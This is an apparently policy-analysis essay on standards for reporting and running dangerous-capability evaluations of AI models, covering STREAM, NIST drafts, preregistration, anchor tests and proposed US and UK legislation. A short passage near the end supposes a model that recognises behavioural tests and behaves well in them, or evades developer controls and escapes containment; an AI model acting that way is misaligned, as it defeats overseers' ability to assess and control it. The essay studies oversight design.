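STREAM is a detailed standard for reporting question-based tests of chemical and biological capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an invented model called Apex 2.7. The examples describe several imaginary tests but can be combined into one assessment.

Suppose the developer publishes only a headline score of 47.3 percent on a test of laboratory protocols. That sounds fairly reassuring. Under STREAM, the report would contain much more:

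| What the report adds | Invented example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A small group with undergraduate science degrees at most and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen | Whether the questions cover what would stop such a group |
| Score that rules the danger out | Below 60 percent, registered in advance | Whether the developer moved the line after seeing the result |
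| Number of questions | 48 | How much the choice of questions could affect the score |
| Other test conditions | Extra tools, longer answers, best of five attempts | Whether the headline score is near the model's best |
| Human comparison | 15 experts, who averaged 62 percent | How the model compares with specialists |
| Disagreements | Three of eight safety staff disputed the risk rating | How close the decision was |

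The headline score is well below the 60 percent line. But the same model scores 52.6 percent with additional scaffolding, which is software that helps it use tools and work in steps. When the developer also raises the resource limits and counts the best of five answers, the score rises to 63.7 percent, over the line and slightly above the experts' average. A developer that published only the headline score would have been truthful, but readers would not have known how close the model was to the line.

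A reader could also object that the highest score is too high because someone with the marking guide picked the best of five answers, which a novice probably couldn't do. The developer also changed the resource limits and the number of answers together, so nobody can tell how much of the last 11 points came from each change.

The confidence interval deserves a closer look too. The report gives it as 42.1 to 52.5 percent, based on ten runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The variation between runs alone would produce a margin of about

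$$1.96 \times \frac{8.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 5.1 \text{ points}$$

which is almost exactly the margin reported. So the interval seems to cover only how much the score varies when the model answers the same 48 questions again. If the reader wants to know how the model would do on similar questions, the margin could be as large as

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.473 \times 0.527}{48}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 points, which would put the upper end at about 61 percent. McCaslin and colleagues offer this interval as an example of exemplary reporting. It is arguably too narrow, but a reader can discover this only because the report gives the number of questions and runs.

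### How published reports score

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the results, the comparison group, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's stated minimum and a full point for including all or most of the further details. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. McCaslin and colleagues consider anything short of full marks insufficient for independent scrutiny.

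*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. By that measure, all three fell well short. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

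A company that combined the best practices from the three reports would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. None of the reports met the other seven. No report gave an example question, fully described elicitation, or specified concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Differences in method can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended version only afterwards,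 so this is not evidence that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide progress.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test.

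It is less clear whether reporting has improved since then. Reed and colleagues give only an overall impression that reports have become more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a later Anthropic system card that describes the elicitation setup, human and AI baselines, and scores that would rule a danger in or out. That is encouraging, but measuring the change would require grading recent reports against the same criteria.

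Reporting on AI tests in general is much worse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt settings. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time.

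Most of these results don't concern severe harm. Software also collected them, so some details counted as missing may exist in documents it didn't process. Still, where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders filled in 16.6 percent of the relevant fields and developers filled in none. This suggests that developers won't reliably supply such details unless someone requires them to.

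### Rules for choosing and running tests

STREAM covers only what a developer reports, but NIST has drafted guidance that also covers the earlier steps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and groups its practices into three stages: setting an objective and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

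Researchers at Princeton University supported this structure in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), but wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Across 14 frontier models and more than 500 benchmark runs, they found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only marginally, which a single run of each test would not have shown.

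The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the NIST draft in its best-practice document of July 2026. It calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Besides separate tuning and final sets, it recommends setting aside a handful of questions for exploring how the model behaves. Assessors should also:

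- keep full logs of the model's answers and of any AI judge's decisions
- record the model version, the company hosting it and the exact code
- number each version of the test

If a score changes, another assessor can then find out whether the model changed or the test did.

The network's document doesn't cover agent tests, red-teaming, uplift studies, building new tests or interpreting results. The first version of STREAM doesn't apply to red-teaming or uplift studies either, though McCaslin and colleagues add some preliminary advice on uplift studies. For example, a reader needs to know whether participants had days or months to learn, and whether they worked with a harmless substitute for the pathogen. So the most developed procedures are for question sets, which usually provide the least direct evidence of what an attacker could do. AISI reports that the network's next guidance will pay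 particular attention to agents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a different approach and specifies qualities that a result must have. The network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three:

- **Internal validity:** the result reflects what the assessor meant to test, and not a fault in the setup.
- **External validity:** the result holds outside the test.
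- **Reproducibility:** somebody else can get the same result.

A regulator can check reproducibility by having another assessor repeat the test, if that assessor has the same model and materials. External validity is much harder to demonstrate for a biological test, because real attacks are too rare to compare with the scores. The code is right to call for both, but it leaves regulators to decide how much evidence is enough.

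NIST's other draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is looser still. It presents a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. An organisation starts from its objectives and combines tests and tools to collect data on the concepts it cares about. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with "one-size-fits-all tests". The framework is meant to suit almost any kind of AI, including agents, and NIST took comments until 6 October. This flexibility is useful to a hospital checking whether a model suits its patients, but it is riskier in a hazard assessment because the developer's objectives would determine which dangers anyone looks for.

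Outside evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such groups, has a standard called AEF-1, which sets conditions on access, conflicts of interest, independence, openness and sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies these conditions by requesting a version of the model without safety filters or safety training and refusing any funding that depends on the results. It also controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

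SecureBio states in its reports when it thinks it had too little access to assess a model properly. In one report on pre-release versions, it specifies which of two versions it tested, at what reasoning setting and on how many benchmarks. But the standard can't make developers grant better access, and a developer that dislikes the conditions could invite another evaluator.

### Registering the plan in advance

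Preregistration means recording the plan before seeing the results. The network describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before assessors begin setting up the model for testing. For a dangerous capability assessment, the most important part of the plan is the rule for turning several results into one decision.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a developer tells the British and American institutes that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. Suppose each condition comes from an independent test that misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The choice of rule then matters a great deal:

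| Rule for raising the rating | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm, registered in advance | 0.03% | 23% |
| At least three alarms, registered in advance | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| The most reassuring result, chosen afterwards | 67% | Almost none |

Either registered rule is far better than picking the most reassuring result afterwards. But the table also shows that registering a rule doesn't make it strict. A developer that registered "all five tests must raise an alarm" would have the same miss rate as one that picked the most reassuring result. Registration would still let outsiders object to the rule before anyone knew whether the model would pass.

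Preregistration suits outside assessors better than developers. A developer works with its model throughout training and may already be able to predict its scores, so it could register a threshold that it knows the model will stay below. Unless a single body keeps the register, the developer could also register several plans with different people and publish the one that gave the most favorable result. STREAM lets developers report whether they registered their interpretation as a public statement or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party keeps sensitive thresholds private, but then only that party can confirm that nobody altered them.

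Using separate sets of questions largely keeps preregistration from interfering with good elicitation, which requires assessors to experiment to find out which prompts and tools work. Assessors can register the final set, the marking guide and the decision rule, then adjust prompts freely on the tuning set. If they later discover a real fault in the test, they can correct it, provided they disclose the change and also report the result under the original plan.

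### What evaluators may withhold

Much of this would be impossible if assessors had to publish everything. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness by default in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to disclose:

- the purpose of the test
- the method
- the model and settings
- the limits and uncertainty of the result
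- any conflicts of interest

It allows evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, adversarial techniques that could help attackers, and test questions that might end up in training data.

Evaluators can also share different information with different audiences. The public might get a general description, while a government institute receives the sensitive details and the developer learns about specific vulnerabilities. When evaluators withhold a dataset, ISED recommends that they describe how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. For the Apex test, evaluators could publish a question with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps removed. Readers could still see how complicated the question was and what kind of answer it required.

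SecureBio shares less with developers. It gives them only overall scores and withholds solutions to its private tests, so that they can't train their models on particular tasks. Evaluators can combine the two approaches by explaining how a jailbreak works, which a developer must know to fix it, while withholding the answers to a virology test, since a developer can learn from the score alone that its model has crossed a threshold.

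Developers might call embarrassing details sensitive to avoid publishing them. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds sensitive details must give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. This is a good safeguard if the statement is specific. Readers would learn something useful from "We reviewed the elicitation records and found that refusals affected two questions," but not from "we received the records." SecureBio also states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, which would be a sensible requirement for everyone.

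### How much of the harm this avoids

The most serious weakness is that a developer can report a bad test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. Under its criteria, a report can get full credit even if the developer did not check its AI judge against experts, tried only one test condition, or left out a human comparison, as long as the report briefly explains each choice. It can even get full credit for stating that the developer did not register its interpretation in advance.

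So a developer could in principle score full marks with an unchecked judge, one test condition, no human comparison and thresholds chosen after the results came in. Supporters of STREAM can fairly reply that these weaknesses would be obvious from the report, so outside experts could criticize it and a regulator could demand better evidence. But this works only if somebody has the authority to reject the assessment, because the developer would already have complied with a law that required only a complete report.

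Procedural standards also do little to make results comparable, because companies can disclose their methods and still use different ones. If one company used the single-answer virology test and another used the harder version, a regulator could not tell from their full reports which model needed attention first.

A third problem is that reporting can become box-ticking. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms and checklists duplicate work and that developers have often not adopted them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial answers by asking for specific facts, such as what expertise the people who wrote the answer key had, as well as how the test was developed. They also supply a three-page template and found that many items need only a few sentences, so completing it should take little effort compared with running the tests. Reuel and colleagues go further and use software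 to collect what developers have already published. This saves labour, but the software can't recover details that developers haven't disclosed, such as a token budget.

The argument over standardizing tests also applies, on a smaller scale, to report templates. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation, and AISI reports that the network's members could not agree on how flexible templates should be. A fixed template makes omissions easy to spot, but one written for question sets would fit an uplift study poorly. A template with a short compulsory core and separate sections for each kind of test would probably suit different studies while still exposing most omissions.

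Finally, detailed reports need competent readers. Most people would not notice that the Apex interval left out the uncertainty from having only 48 questions. If every developer copied that example, they would all overstate their confidence, so shared procedures can spread mistakes just as shared tests can. Grading the reports also takes judgement. For most of the tests, two analysts graded the reports independently, all three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and the companies could object. Reed and colleagues still expect reasonable people to dispute some of the grades.

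If the details of an assessment are published, and only then, a few specialists at a government institute or university can examine them and explain any serious problem to readers who aren't experts. Public funding for these specialists is therefore nearly as important as the reporting rules.

### A few shared anchor tests

An intermediate option is to require a few common tests and leave the rest of the assessment open. Regulators could use these anchor tests to compare models and to interpret each developer's private results. Exam boards similarly put the same questions in different versions of an exam to find out which version was harder.

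Suppose two developers both run an anchor test and a private test of the same biological skill:

| | Anchor test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's model | 50% | 30% |
| Developer B's model | 50% | 70% |

The anchor scores suggest that A's private test is harder, whereas someone who saw only the private scores would think that B's model was far more capable. A regulator could then avoid flagging only B's model, as a 40 percent threshold on both private tests would have done. This inference assumes that the private tests measure the same ability as the anchor, so it would not hold if A tested laboratory skills and B tested knowledge of published papers.

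The private tests can also help protect the anchor. If A's next model improved from 30 to 45 percent on the private test but fell from 50 to 35 percent on the anchor, the regulator should ask whether training had targeted the anchor. A rise on the anchor alone might mean its questions had leaked. An anchor of only 20 questions would be too small for this, because chance alone could explain such changes.

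Biology already has something close to an anchor. All three reports that Reed and colleagues graded included a version of SecureBio's virology test, so agreeing on its format and scoring would have made the results much easier to compare with little extra work. But an anchor can also fail. o3 and o1 scored equally, and the single-answer format may have become too easy to distinguish them, in which case using it as an anchor would have given everyone the same false reassurance.

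For this reason, a regulator should not treat a low score on the anchors as grounds for clearing a model, though a high score could trigger further testing. An outside body could hold the questions and regularly replace some of them, much as SecureBio keeps private sets to check for leaks. Using anchors from several organisations would keep any one evaluator's idea of the danger from dominating.

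Two or three anchors for each type of danger would probably be enough. A fault in a single anchor could distort every comparison if there were no others, but running ten would leave developers and outside assessors little time for their own tests. Three anchors would cost $150,000 per model at $50,000 per run, the figure assumed earlier for an existing set of hacking tasks. That would be a burden mainly for small developers.

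## Which facts decide whether benefits outweigh harms

A few anchor tests would be a modest requirement. Some people want to standardize far more, and others would leave even the anchors to developers. Much of this disagreement is about measurable facts, such as how often developers pick favourable tests. A simple model helps show which of these facts matter, because changing some of its numbers reverses the policies' ranking.

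### A model of the main policies

In the earlier example, four independent tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones. A selective developer releases the model if it passes any one test, while a careful developer holds it back if any test flags it.

A regulator could instead name one common test. Assume developers then optimize for it and its miss rate doubles to 40 percent, while a separate test they don't know still misses 20 percent.

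| Policy | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Developer picks one pass from four tests | 59% | Almost none |
| Weakened common test alone | 40% | 5% |
| Common test plus a separate test, correlation 0.5 | 18% | 7% |
| Common test plus a separate test, independent errors | 8% | 10% |
| Model must pass all four tests | 0.16% | 19% |

The top and bottom rows can both happen when developers choose their own tests, so the average result depends on how many of them are selective. If a share $s$ of dangerous models comes from selective developers and the rest from careful ones, free choice misses

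$$0.59s + 0.0016(1-s)$$

of all dangerous models. An exclusive common test with miss rate $m$ does better when

$$s > \frac{m-0.0016}{0.589}$$

At a miss rate of 40 percent, the weakened common test is the better choice only if selective developers build more than 68 percent of dangerous models, about twice the share needed for the unweakened test. Adding the separate test lowers the break-even share to 30 percent if the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 13 percent if they are independent. So a regulator who thinks about half of developers are selective should reject the weakened test by itself but accept it with the separate test.

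The result changes if the common test is a minimum and careful developers keep running their other tests. The minimum is then better than free choice even if very few developers are selective, because it helps with the selective ones and is only a small burden on the careful ones. But some careful developers may do only what the rule requires. If 30 percent of dangerous models come from selective developers, the minimum is still better as long as no more than about a fifth of careful developers drop their other tests. If half of dangerous models come from selective developers, the limit rises to nearly half of careful developers.

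Correlation among the four original tests can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that with probability $\rho$ all four give the same verdict on a dangerous model for some shared reason, and that otherwise they are independent. A selective developer then gets a dangerous model through with probability

$$0.2\rho + 0.59(1-\rho)$$

This falls below 40 percent once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.49. Beyond that point, the weakened common test is worse than letting every developer pick, because a developer gains little by picking among tests that usually agree. Agreement between tests also hurts a careful developer, who would miss about 10 percent of dangerous models at a correlation of 0.5.

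Requiring all four tests catches more dangerous models than the common test with an independent second one, but it also flags more harmless models. If a tenth of models are dangerous, the extra tests are worth it when missing a dangerous model does more than about 10 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, it must do more than about 110 times as much harm. A possible biological attack seems to meet even that condition easily, though many missed models would never cause any harm.

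The model is somewhat biased toward free choice because it assumes that nobody optimizes for the four original tests. A developer that expects to publish its result on one of them might well optimize for that test.

### Seven questions and how to answer them

The model's inputs cover four of the questions below. The other three are about how the standard would work over time and who would act on it.

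| Question | What the answers favour | A measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers use their freedom to select or to diversify? | Selecting favours a common minimum; diversifying favours leaving the choice open | Published results compared with every result in the developers' logs |
| How valid is the best current test? | High validity favours prescribing it; low validity favours procedural rules | Its miss rate on models whose abilities assessors have established in other ways |
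| Do alternative tests miss the same models? | Different misses favour requiring several; shared misses favour one test, or a new kind of test | How often two tests miss the same dangerous model |
| How fast does a test lose value once known? | Slow loss favours a published test; fast loss favours hidden or changing tasks | The gap between scores on published tasks and on matching secret ones |
| Can revision keep pace? | If so, a standard can name tests; if not, it should name procedures | Months needed to build a test, compared with months until models solve it |
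| Who controls the standard? | Independent control makes common thresholds safer; control by incumbents favours accepting several methods | Who proposed each change, and how often the standard delays a model from one of its writers |
| Does a result trigger a decision or only inform one? | A binding result needs several tests and an appeal; an informative one can rest on a cheaper common test | How often an alarm changes a release date or adds safeguards |

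Selection may be the easiest to measure, if auditors can see the logs. Suppose they examine 40 assessments in which a developer ran four tests and published one, and rank the four by how far each result fell below its own danger line. Without selection, the published result would be the most reassuring of the four in about 10 cases, and rarely in more than 16 by chance. A count of 25 would be good evidence of selection, although the auditors would still need to check whether the developers had an innocent reason.

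Validity is harder to establish. In a post for CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman say the field still has open questions that researchers must answer before it can mature. An assessor can check whether a new test identifies dangerous older models, but the same test may not work on future ones.

Assessors may not yet be able to measure how strongly two tests' errors are correlated. Two tests that each miss 20 percent of dangerous models would both miss about 2 in 50 if their errors were independent, and about 6 in 50 if the correlation were 0.5. An assessor who found that both tests missed 4 couldn't tell which was right. There are also far fewer than 50 frontier models that everyone agrees are dangerous. Assessors could train small models to have an ability and hide it, then see which tests find it, but the results might not carry over to larger models.

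A regulator can measure how quickly a test becomes unreliable by writing 200 tasks and publishing a random half. The two halves should be about equally hard, whereas a rewritten test might be easier or harder than the original. If new models later score differently on the two halves, the gap would suggest leaked answers or suppressed knowledge. With 100 tasks in each half, only a gap of about 14 percentage points or more would stand out from chance.

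The record on revising standards is discouraging. Oxford AIGI's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) observes that drafters of formal standards for AI risk management update them less regularly than developers update their own frameworks. No one has shown that a committee could build new cyber ranges as fast as models solve them, so a standard that names particular tasks needs a ready supply of new ones, at least for hacking.

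Whether developers must act on a test's result can matter more than how good the test is. Suppose developers run all four independent tests but act on only half of the alarms. They would stop about 50 percent of dangerous models, while a binding common test would stop 60 percent even after optimization had weakened it. The binding test does better whenever developers act on less than about 60 percent of alarms. Voluntary promises have had mixed results so far. METR records that sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish safety policies and four more joined later, but only twelve had published one by December 2025.

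A binding rule also needs someone able to apply it. In June OpenAI proposed a federal assessment that models would have to pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this requirement would be only as binding as the testing centre's capacity allowed. OpenAI's plan relied on private assessors, an industry that someone would have to build from scratch. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, the government might do the testing faster and more independently itself. That seems right if the centre gets enough staff, but its present budget would not pay for many.

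### Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control

The answers differ so much between hazards that one policy for all three would probably be a mistake.

Hacking is the easiest dangerous capability to test. Software can usually tell whether an attack worked, and assessors can compare scores with the flaws that models find in real programs. But the tests soon become too easy. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023, which need less than a year of experience, and that by 2025 they could do tasks that typically need more than ten years. Open models are also catching up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If a regulator holds back a dangerous closed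 model, defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download something similar.

This favours common budgets, scoring and infrastructure for hacking tests, with tasks that change often. Containment is also a good candidate for a common rule, because an agent that escapes can hurt outsiders whatever the test. AISI resumed most of its evaluations in late September after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering its test design. Every tester could adopt such controls without adopting AISI's tasks.

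In biology, a question set may stay hard for longer than a cyber range, but real attacks are too rare to check it against. Different question sets probably also miss many of the same dangerous models, because none of them measures whether a person can do the laboratory work. If four quizzes each missed 20 percent of dangerous models, with a correlation of 0.8 in the sense used above, 16 percent would still get past all four. One quiz and one laboratory trial that missed 30 percent, with independent errors, would together miss only 6 percent.

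Common effort in biology may be better used to fund a few good trials and let every regulator use the results. But one badly designed trial could mislead everyone for a year or more, so outsiders should review the design before the trial starts. A numerical threshold would be premature, as Anterola and colleagues concluded.

Loss of control is the hardest case for a common test. A hacking range can show whether a model can break out of a network, but the danger also depends on what the model would choose to do when it thinks its actions are real. If a dangerous model recognizes behavioural tests and behaves well in all of them, twenty tests may be no more likely to catch it than one. In that case the model itself makes the tests fail together, so giving each assessor a different scenario won't fix the problem.

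Here a second method has to work differently, for instance by examining the model's internal activity or monitoring its behaviour in ordinary use. Transcripts can also help, and AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, for following an agent's work and checking an interpretation of it against the record. Common rules about logs, access and incident reports would give outsiders material to study without showing developers which behaviour to train for. A standard pass mark would be much more dangerous, because nobody knows how many misaligned models would meet it.

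A model could evade its developer's controls during training or internal use, so a test just before public release may come too late.

### What each side would standardize

The AI Security Institute (AISI) starts from that last problem in its October 2026 plan, arguing that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI plans to develop voluntary best practice with industry, which could later inform formal standards. This work belongs mainly to the procedural layer. The plan follows the prime minister's September commitment to work towards principles and standards for secure and appropriately transparent development.

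The institute sounded more doubtful in March 2025, when its director said people should not expect mature standards for current AI applications while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Its newer position is compatible with that, since best practice can change faster than a formal standard.

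Its weakness is that developers can decline to take part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI can't compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, and they think its early access to models has been under threat. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list what is missing, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop a model. Their list begins with defining the harms and the acceptable risks, which would mean standardizing vocabulary and thresholds as well as procedure.

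Developers hold different positions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. The requirement would standardize reporting but leave the choice of tests open. OpenAI admits it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as aviation's, and it expects its guidelines to change.

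Anthropic's draft bill would standardize the legal threshold for blocking a model and who may assess it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and examine each lab periodically. Labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading its developer's controls would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

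Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. Evaluators might be able to show this for hacking by demonstrating an attack, but it would be difficult to show for biology, where the evidence is slow and indirect. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

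Many sceptics of early standards would still regulate. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so fixed rules won't work. He favours a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* similarly argues for licensing private verifiers, because the necessary tests don't exist yet and nobody can say when testing has been sufficient.

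These sceptics would standardize the verifiers' licence and duties but let the tests change. This is a reasonable way to keep the tests open to revision, but it depends on incidents being frequent enough to reveal a bad verifier. A verifier that misjudges hacking risk might be found out within months, while one that misjudges biological risk could be wrong for years before anything happened.

All three of the American bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they would make common:

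| Bill | Who tests | What it would mainly standardize |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The system of outside verification, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The decision to release, through a licence for each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The safety standards a model must meet, before internal as well as public use |

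If FRONTIER or MONITOR lets developers choose their verifier, they may be able to pick a lenient one. SAFE avoids this, but its single government team could come to rely on one set of tests, which developers could learn to pass. SAFE would also let the testing centre limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which goes well beyond assessment.

Any of the bills would give the American government a very different role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government, responsible for guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements. A centre with those duties may find it awkward to refuse a company permission to release its best model.

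People's view of a whole bill can depend on whether its federal rule is a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft that FRONTIER came from the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have displaced so many state laws. The three current bills avoid that problem. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" that would adapt as the technology changes.

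Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that a regulator set standards that could never drop below their earlier level, and that the scheme lapse after nine years unless Congress renews it. The rule against lowering standards makes it harder for companies, or an administration friendly to them, to weaken the requirements. It suits duties such as independent testing better than it suits test scores, because replacing a faulty test with a better one could look like lowering the standard.

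SAFE has the most demanding standards of the three bills, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At AISI's estimated rate, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but for the first 18 months would have to decide when to use that power without the standards the bill is meant to create.
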